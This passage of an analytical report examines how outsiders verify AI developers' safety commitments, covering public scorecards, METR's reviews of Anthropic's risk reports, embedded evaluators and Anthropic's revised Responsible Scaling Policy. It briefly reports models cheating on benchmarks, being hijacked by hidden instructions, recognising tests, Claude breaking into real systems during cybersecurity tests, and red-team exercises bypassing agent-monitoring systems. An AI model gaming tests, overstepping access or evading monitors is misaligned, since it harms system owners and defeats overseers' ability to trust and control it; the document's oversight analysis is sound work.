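The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit, and the institute counts participation as a separate item. Mistral therefore received an F partly because it did not answer the survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting a response to the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

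Openness can also expose a company to more criticism than silence would. OpenAI was the only developer to explain how its outside testing relates to its internal use of a model, and the explanation was unflattering because outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use.

The index is the best public source for a general comparison, but its items cover both conduct and policy views. One item is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A developer could reject that statement and still run its own laboratory carefully. The grades for frameworks also reflect other safety work. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- without having published a framework, partly because reviewers credited them for having safety teams.

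A company's rank can change between editions for reasons other than its conduct. Since the previous edition, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. But the institute added items on major safety incidents and military use, and for the first time, xAI did not answer the survey. Worse conduct probably contributed to xAI's fall too, since reviewers cited reports that its Grok model had generated sexual images of children, but the ranking alone doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

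Trackers devoted to the Seoul commitments simply record whether a company has published a framework. METR's running list does this, as does one item in the AI Safety Index. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) similarly counts twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. Such counts are easy to keep current, but broader trackers are harder to maintain. Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, which grades companies on a wide range of safety practices, was last up to date in September 2025.

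### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

The ranking of two companies can change with the question researchers ask. Google DeepMind scores well above Meta on most public scorecards, but Meta scored one point higher in SaferAI's study.

| Scorecard | What the researchers graded | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence on the White House pledge (Google as a whole) | 77% | 67% |
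| Stelling and colleagues | The text of each company's framework | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | A wide range of safety practices | 20% | 5% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Six areas of safety and governance | 1.76 (C-) | 1.06 (D) |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Six areas of safety and governance | 2.01 (C) | 1.32 (D+) |

Most of the disagreement comes from what each group of researchers counted. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta credit for explaining how a model could lead to each catastrophe on its list, and for firmer commitments to monitor models after release. They marked Google DeepMind down for wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch gave credit for published safety research and model cards, where Google DeepMind does well, but Stelling and colleagues did not.

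The weight given to each criterion can also change which company ranks higher. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 23% for risk identification, 27% for analysis, 20% for treatment and 15% for governance, and gave Google DeepMind 22%, 21%, 27% and 12% on the same criteria. With equal weights, Meta leads by 21.25% to 20.5%. If risk treatment counted double, on the view that safeguards matter more than documents about risk, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8% to 21.0%. Neither weighting is obviously wrong, so it is sensible to conclude that the two frameworks were about equally good.

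Judgement and timing account for some of the rest. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index uses SaferAI's items for its section on frameworks, but its reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The reviewers read newer versions of both frameworks and could weight the items as they liked. They also worried that Meta had narrowed the risks it covers and had not disclosed its thresholds.

SaferAI's result is more useful to a regulator who wants to know what a company has committed to do. Someone deciding which developer to trust with a dangerous model would learn more from the broader scorecards, because they cover conduct as well as promises.

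### What a public score leaves out

When researchers find no evidence that a company has kept a commitment, they can't tell whether it has done nothing or has acted privately. This uncertainty is greatest for the security of model weights, because publishing the details could help a thief. The 17% average is therefore a poor estimate of how well companies protect their weights. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade weight security because companies disclose so little about it. Companies can still disclose some measures, apparently without giving attackers much help. Anthropic has disclosed that it has a programme for insider threats, and Microsoft and OpenAI have described secure research environments.

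A score for promises can also overrate a company. Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value, so a company that promised a great deal and did little would score higher than a careful company that wrote little down. xAI, for instance, lost no marks for releasing a model without the documentation its framework had promised. Stelling and colleagues point out that public ratings may even encourage companies to make impressive commitments to improve their reputation. The Future of Life Institute does consider conduct, but it has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

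A company may truthfully document a safety practice that it carried out poorly. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming. Yet Transformer, citing The Washington Post, reported that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week, and that a whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A yes-or-no question about red-teaming can't distinguish rushed testing from thorough testing. SaferAI's graded scale has the same weakness, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company could score well for having capability thresholds that are too high to catch anything, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the necessary expertise.

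Testing models directly is one way to rely less on company documents. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, has launched a tracker that covers 17 benchmarks of how models behave as agents, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score in 0.8% of cases, while xAI's Grok 4.7 did so in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to hijack with hidden instructions, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time.

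Tests of a company's models can show where their behaviour differs from the company's claims. They do not show whether the board receives safety reports or whether anyone can stop a launch. The results may also make a model look better than it is if it recognises the test, and Bengio and colleagues say models now recognise tests more often.

### The cost of checking a broad promise

Every practice a company adds to a commitment gives outsiders something else to check. Wang and colleagues' two scorers produced 960 initial scores in total, each backed by a source and a quotation. One more item would have meant sixteen more searches, and one more company thirty more. Stelling and colleagues read over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, or roughly 130 words per judgement. When a company revises its framework, researchers have to repeat part of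 that work. xAI's 2025 framework had only two numerical limits, so an outsider could have checked them with two comparisons per model if xAI had published both results.

Researchers with limited time have to choose between covering more material and examining it more closely. In 2024, SaferAI rated companies on all their public documents. It later rated only their safety frameworks, partly because model cards vary so much in detail and partly because large companies publish more, which could bias the scores in their favor. The Future of Life Institute chose to cover more material, and its index has four items on safety frameworks, compared with SaferAI's 65 criteria.

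Broad commitments also make a total score harder to interpret. In Wang and colleagues' system, every item counts equally, so the seven items on public reporting make up 23% of the total, while the three on model weights make up 10%. A company could leave its weights completely unprotected and still score 90%. If the eight commitments counted equally, the average score would fall from 53% to 49%, and Microsoft would overtake Google. With a narrow commitment, a company has fewer chances to offset a serious failure with good marks on easier items.

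It is hard to say whether this work changes what companies do. Wang and colleagues cite research on an older scorecard, which Ranking Digital Rights uses to grade technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. The research found that the scores gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information. Such information helps outsiders put pressure on companies, but the finding does not show that the companies then behave better.

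### Three recommendations for new commitments

Wang and colleagues end with three recommendations, which would also make future checks cheaper.

1. Make commitments precise. The text should state the goal and the evidence that would be enough to show that a company has met it. This detail can go in an appendix if the main document needs to stay readable.
2. Target them. The White House asked companies to protect model weights even if they largely did not develop models. Negotiators should write commitments for a particular company or for a particular role in the AI supply chain.
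3. Let the public verify them. Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that says what they did about each commitment and whether they did anything differently because of it.

These recommendations come from the difficulty of scoring the White House pledge. There is a strong case that commitments written this way are easier to check, but nobody has yet shown that companies comply with them more often.

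Targeting commitments to each company would have removed many of the empty judgements in Wang and colleagues' study. Leaving out the four labelling items for the eight companies without audio or visual models would have removed 32. The White House had already tried to adapt the pledge. According to Wang and colleagues, the September 2023 text covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model, rather than the industry's best. That change made the pledge relevant to companies behind the frontier, but it still meant little to a company that trained no models. The White House went further in 2024 with separate commitments on sexual images made or shared without consent, under which Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties suited to their platforms. But a company that negotiates its own terms may obtain easy ones, and outsiders will find it harder to compare the company with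 its rivals.

Public reports are useful only if the commitment is precise enough to check them against. Anthropic has a web page that lists what it has done on each of its voluntary commitments, and Wang and colleagues praise the page as a model for other companies. But several companies have claimed credit that the researchers did not give them. Salesforce counted a reward programme without specifying that it covered AI systems. Meta counted its public documents as sharing information with governments and other companies, but the researchers gave those points only for sharing information that was not already public.

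Together, the recommendations could make the promise about model weights more specific. For example, every company that trains frontier models could commit to running an insider-threat programme, giving only named roles access to the weights, and having an independent security firm confirm both within six months. The public would see the firm's name and conclusion, but the details would stay secret. Outsiders could then check whether a company had met the deadline, but they would have to trust someone with inside access to judge how good the protection was.

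## Checking commitments from inside the company

In an external review, outsiders with non-public access assess a company's safety claims or controls. The reviewers might read internal documents, question staff, test unreleased models or search records of what those models did. They can then check whether a published summary matches the evidence behind it, which people with only public documents have to take on trust.

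### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers one section of the February report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

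Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so it also considered the model unlikely to automate dangerous research elsewhere. Most of its autonomy tests had saturated, so the claim about entry-level researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

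METR considered whether Anthropic had presented the evidence for its main claims clearly, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed with the claims. Anthropic gave a small METR team the survey questions, details of its follow-up conversations with respondents, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for faster AI research. The team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

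Part of the story was already public. Anthropic had disclosed in the model's system card that five employees did not at first choose the answer implying the least risk. It followed up with them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report then stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. With the non-public material, METR found several problems:

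- One of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".
- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".
- Anthropic told employees that the survey would help it rule the threshold in or out, and asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". This wording may have encouraged them to underrate the model.
- Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think it had pressed them hard, but saw only summaries of the conversations.

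The second problem is the most serious, because an employee who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1%. If fifteen people all put it at 40%, their answers would hardly support a claim of very low risk.

METR also disputed the argument itself. It said AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it, for example if models ran every experiment while people chose the overall direction. It also said Anthropic had not argued for its assumption that automated AI research would become dangerous earlier than automated research in other fields.

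| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to treat the risk as low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |
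| If Anthropic became less confident of the model's limits, its reports would need to be more comprehensive | Sufficient | Agrees |

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but did not accept the company's argument for it. METR relied on its own evaluations and on the lack of any credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field during months of public use. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

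Anthropic had the right to redact the review and even to veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published more of the evidence behind its report. The work ran from March 6 to May 8, and the result did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had assessed by then.

METR wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. In the updated version, METR no longer objects to how Anthropic presented the evidence, although the survey was as weak as before. METR (2026) recommends reading the original, which is sensible because a company can correct a sentence much more easily than it can produce better evidence.

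### The sabotage review and later reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) also concerned Opus 4.6 but addressed a different danger, that the model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, including five passages missing from the public version, along with a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

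METR was more favorable about the evidence, finding that Anthropic had generally represented it clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. The March review also discussed what Anthropic had redacted for the public version, so its readers learned more about what had been left out. METR again wrote two versions because it expected Anthropic to update the public report (METR, 2026).

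METR has since reviewed two sections of the August report, with very different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight.

METR interviewed Anthropic employees and had about 11 weeks of access to internal data for its review of the automated research section of the company's Risk Report, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning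 threshold, although the company had said they had not.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's uncertainty range, about 1.3 to 3 times, includes values both below and above the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. The evidence included benchmark scores for unreleased models. Someone with only public documents could not have made this estimate as confidently, because those models improve the company's research before anyone outside can measure them.

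### Repeating a measurement or judging an argument

An auditor can check a narrow, numerical commitment by repeating the measurement. For example, xAI's former limit required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. To check this, the auditor would need the private benchmark, the exact model and filters that customers use, the rule for scoring answers, and a record of earlier attempts. If the auditor then drew 1,000 new prompts and the model answered 70 of them, the auditor could report a breach with some confidence, because a model exactly at the 5% limit would answer that many less than 1% of the time. A second auditor could repeat the test.

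Checking a comprehensive commitment usually requires judgment. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight main claims, some with several subclaims. The claims cover what models can do covertly, how Anthropic trains them and whether its safeguards would limit harm. A reviewer who rejects one claim has to decide how much that weakens the rest, and another competent reviewer might decide differently. A simple pass or fail would also have left out METR's main finding about the February report, that Anthropic had reached a reasonable conclusion on inadequate evidence.

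Reviewers can be more confident in some of these opinions if they test a control directly. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks trying to get past a company's systems for monitoring its own agents, one at Anthropic in March 2026 and one at OpenAI in October. Both found new vulnerabilities. A successful bypass proves that a control can fail, but three weeks without one would be only moderate evidence that the control works.

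An outside review can also expose problems before the reviewer has read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Preparing material for an outside reviewer evidently made Anthropic's own checks more thorough. A test of a narrow commitment, such as a limit on refusals, would have given Anthropic no reason to collect those transcripts.

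### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI made the same promise days later. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI used the phrase "editorial independence".

The negotiations were harder than those statements suggested. As late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. That fear is reasonable, particularly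 because METR had disclosed two security incidents that year, though METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic does try to share details of architecture after an internal check when the stakes justify it.

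METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has set up three tiers:

1. Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons on these terms.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge.
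3. Evaluators have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those of the second tier.

In September, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, became the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Faculty's work is at an early stage, and its terms were still unsettled in October.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the promise but argues that the labs have not delivered full employee-like access, because of their intellectual property. The exclusion of model architecture supports this criticism. Still, six people who can search internal tools and talk to staff will probably learn far more than a team that has only been sent a report.

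OpenAI's progress on its own promise is less clear. The company let a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, test its monitoring for three weeks in October. They had substantial access, but only for one purpose and a limited time, unlike a permanent team that chooses what to examine.

### What evaluators could check in Amodei's latest promises

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation and describes steps that Anthropic has taken towards them voluntarily. The company has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next frontier model. The start moved from November 2026 to January 2027 so that Anthropic could improve its protection of model weights and its alignment work. It may wait longer if those improvements fall short, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期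 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic has also:

- moved dozens of technical staff to safety, security and similar work, with more than 100 others to follow
- started to require clusters with tightly restricted access for its most sensitive training and inference
- begun assessing risks when it trains models and uses them internally

In another trial, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Staff may still use the model for safety and security research once Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe for internal use. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

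The 14-day wait is a narrow commitment that only an insider can test, because outsiders cannot see when a training run ended or which model a researcher used the next morning. An embedded evaluator with access to the right logs could check both. The commitment also needs a clear boundary between maintenance and research on the next model. If a researcher uses the new model to fix a fault in the training software, the work might count as either, and an evaluator would need a rule for deciding.

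Evaluators could check the postponement by looking at the start date. They would find it harder to judge whether the safeguards had improved enough by January, because Anthropic has not published a standard for how much improvement is required.

### The Accord's auditors and board committees

The White House Accord requires an external auditor or evaluator and an independent board committee, but it does not specify how the reviews should work. It is unclear which of the six signatories have appointed either one specifically for the accord. The accord's first deadline is the end of December 2026.

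Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the closest known match to the auditor's role, and OpenAI already has a board committee that oversees decisions under its Preparedness Framework. Neither arrangement proves compliance. An auditor under the accord is meant to assess whether a company's controls work and report to the board committee, whereas METR's published terms cover access and publication. A company could also name an evaluator by the deadline but give it only a narrow question. A useful announcement would name the evaluator, the committee's members, and the controls the evaluator may test.

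### How independent the reviewers are

METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic says its evaluators should have no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. METR keeps the embedded team's work from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on separate projects.

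However, a reviewer can depend on access as much as on money. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the reviewer back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but Anthropic chose its reviewer, METR, itself.

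The company has often chosen the scope as well. Anthropic decided what evidence to include in the February report, and METR reviewed one section but not those on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when thezvi wrote about it. Embedded evaluators will probably have more freedom, since Anthropic says those it has worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions.

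METR's right to publish has grown over time:

| Work | Main access | Anthropic's power over publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February report, automated research (published May 2026) | Survey details, internal review, written answers | Veto and redaction | None |
| August report, misalignment (October 2026) | Internal version of the report | Veto and redaction | None |
| August report, automated research (November 2026) | Extensive internal data and interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | Extensive |
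| Embedded team (announced October 2026) | Close to an employee's | Redaction in narrow, predefined categories | Not yet known |

Anthropic made the most redactions when METR had the best access, so a lack of redactions may mean that a review contains few secrets, not that it is more independent. But the November redactions removed some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, including its analysis of what might slow the acceleration. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR could at least disclose that the redactions mattered, so readers know to treat the published reasoning as incomplete.

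A company can influence a report without redacting it. METR and Redwood visited OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The on-site work was planned for two days but took six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that they had edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They also acknowledged that their judgement calls had been shaped by the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

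After an adverse finding, the company mostly decides what to do. METR criticized the survey and so expected clearer wording from Anthropic, but no rule required a better survey. The November review had no automatic effect either, because Anthropic decides whether its threshold is met. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stands in relation to the policy. A commitment would be stronger if the company had to add safeguards when a reviewer found that a threshold had plausibly been crossed, and keep them until it had responded publicly to the finding.

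### Checks by the company's own people

Even an embedded team cannot examine everything, so a lot depends on company staff whose job is to find problems early. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit, a team that checks whether the company follows its own rules and ideally reports to the board. Some of those companies may have internal auditors but have not committed to keeping them. An outside reviewer would find it much harder to judge a management system that nobody inside the company had tested first.

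Most developers' internal checks are hard to see from outside. METR's reviews give some information about Anthropic's, because Anthropic showed METR internal reviews of the sabotage report and of the section on automated research. Anthropic's August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. That review may catch errors, but it is hardly independent, because Claude is the subject of the assessment.

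Responsible officers and board committees can act only on the information they receive. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve its risk reports before the board receives them, so a director may learn of a concern only after the people who want to proceed have responded to it. Having internal auditors report directly to the board would reduce this problem.

Staff also need a way to raise concerns that their managers would prefer to ignore. In October 2026, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and publicly argued that AI companies are not nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes him as saying that the problem needs changes in culture as well as rules. His resignation suggests that someone who knew the company's safety evidence well no longer expected to fix the problem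 from inside, though it does not show that OpenAI's reporting channels failed.

Embedded evaluators could give employees another channel for raising concerns. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. METR has also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. One measure discussed for preventing leaks was to have company employees observe evaluators as they work. That might protect trade secrets, but an engineer is unlikely to tell an evaluator that a launch was rushed while a colleague is listening.

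## How commitments change when they become costly

A company can revise a safety policy it wrote itself, so a reviewer who checks only the current version may miss conduct that would have broken the previous one. Anthropic replaced the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. This is the best-documented case of such a revision because the company has kept the policy's old versions online since 2023.

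### What version 2.2 required

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added protection against persistent attempts at misuse and against theft of the model's weights by non-state attackers. Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below that threshold.

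The policy also said what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready:

1. Interim measures: Anthropic could use quicker substitutes that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or storing its weights on an isolated network.
2. Withdrawal: if no substitute reduced the risk enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights.
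3. Pause: Anthropic would not train another model of equal or greater ability until ASL-3 security was in place.

These rules were strict, but Anthropic expected to need the harsher ones rarely. The pause also depended only on security, so Anthropic could keep training stronger models before it had finished its protections against misuse.

Anthropic's rules for the next level were much less complete. If a model could dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic would need at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states. It had not yet worked out what ASL-4 involved, but promised to do so before training or deploying such a model. Anthropic had committed to a standard without knowing whether it could meet it.

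Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and says its Responsible Scaling Policy pushed it to build better filters for chemical and biological weapons. By the company's own account, it kept a precise commitment that cost money.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strongest safeguards are now among the industry recommendations, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Risk reports and a roadmap of public goals now fill much of the role that fixed safety levels had.

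Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still requires delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, one that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams.

- Anthropic is ahead: it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
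- Rivals are careful: Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

This leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which Anthropic can continue because a rival is close behind and has weak or unknown safeguards. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to stop unless it could show that its own safeguards were good enough. Under version 3.0, it has to stop only if it can show something about other companies, and it admits that it will often lack the information to do so, which means that uncertainty now mostly favours continuing rather than stopping.

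Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then:

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Makes clear that "double the rate of progress" refers to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, and that Anthropic may pause in other situations too |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
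| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Narrows the threshold for automated research, limits who must receive unredacted risk reports, and requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions |

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest in METR's catalogue, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the policy does not require it. That may be sincere, as the company has since postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model even though no clause in the policy clearly required the delay. But in announcing the delay, Amodei wrote that safety depends on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Anthropic tried to make holding back a requirement in version 2.2, whereas version 3.4 relies mainly on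 the company's willingness.

### The automated research threshold as a test

The difference may already matter. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that Anthropic activated part of its policy the day before its shares were due to start trading in November. Citing CASRAI, a research administration organisation, the article also reports that Anthropic changed its filing with the US stock market regulator from saying that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development to saying, by November 10, that it "has met" it. An AI system wrote the article from second-hand sources, so this is weak evidence, although it fits METR's finding that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July.

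If the report is right, Anthropic must now get outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on such a model. It must also say whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. At this threshold, the recommendations include a strong argument that even a state could not steal the weights and that even the chief executive could not misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. If Anthropic falls short, it has to delay only when it is clearly ahead or all its rivals are demonstrably careful.

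Version 2.2 would have been stricter, though its threshold for dramatic acceleration was not identical. For a model that crossed that threshold, Anthropic needed security against states and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Without that security, Anthropic would have had to stop or invoke an exception based on its rivals' conduct.

### Anthropic's reasons

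Anthropic mainly argues that the risk to the world depends on all developers together. If one company pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies determine the pace of development, and the company that paused becomes less able to do useful safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Whether one developer's pause makes the world safer depends on how much it increases the risk from other developers. Suppose a careful developer adds 1 percentage point a year to the risk of a catastrophe and a careless one adds 4. If the careful developer pauses, the total risk falls only if the careless developer's contribution rises by less than 1 point in response. Anthropic's announcement doesn't estimate how large this increase would be. The increase might also be slow to appear, because a pause in training under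 version 2.2 would have left Anthropic free to sell and study its existing models.

The second argument is that Anthropic made exact promises before it understood the risks. Anthropic found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it cannot make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

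Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, US policy moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had in mind may also be impossible for one company to build alone. The research organisation RAND describes a security standard for protecting against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible", and expects that meeting it will require help from national security agencies.

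Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It was right to reject that option, because a company that kept the word "pause" but quietly lowered the standard that triggers it would have looked more reliable than it was. However, Anthropic could have kept the unconditional pause for the safeguards it knew how to build, so the difficulty of the highest standard does not explain why it had to give up that pause.

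### Karnofsky's defence and the critics' reply

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the change in a personal capacity. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that the policy never bound Anthropic irrevocably. The company could always revise it, and had always warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He expects some people to be upset at the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", and concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself in that way.

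In a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections. The opening page calls the policy a public commitment and does not mention this exception, so a reader could reasonably have thought the commitment was unconditional.

Critics say that people relied on that reading. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls many conversations about whether Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to advance AI capabilities. In almost every one, he writes, employees told him that the scaling policy was different because it was an explicit commitment, and that he should hold the company to it. He makes an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments he found consistent. Another commenter disputes this, noting that Karnofsky had written the report *If-Then Commitments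 for AI Risk Reduction*.

These are one person's recollections, and employees cannot bind a company in conversation. But the recollections suggest that the promise shaped how some staff understood their employer and answered its critics. If so, Anthropic benefited from people reading its policy as a firm commitment while keeping the right to interpret it more loosely.

Others say they never believed the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, wrote that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever trusted the policy, and that he had been right to call it empty. A commenter on thezvi's essay quoting him asked where Yudkowsky had called it empty beforehand. That description is too strong, since the policy led to the ASL-3 safeguards.

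A better criticism is that goals a company can change whenever it likes do not bind it. Anthropic could also change version 2.2 of its policy, so the difference is one of degree. A voluntary promise binds a company only to the extent that breaking or openly withdrawing it is embarrassing. Anthropic accepted that embarrassment once, in February 2026. The current policy allows it to go ahead with a dangerous model, so it could now do so without withdrawing anything.

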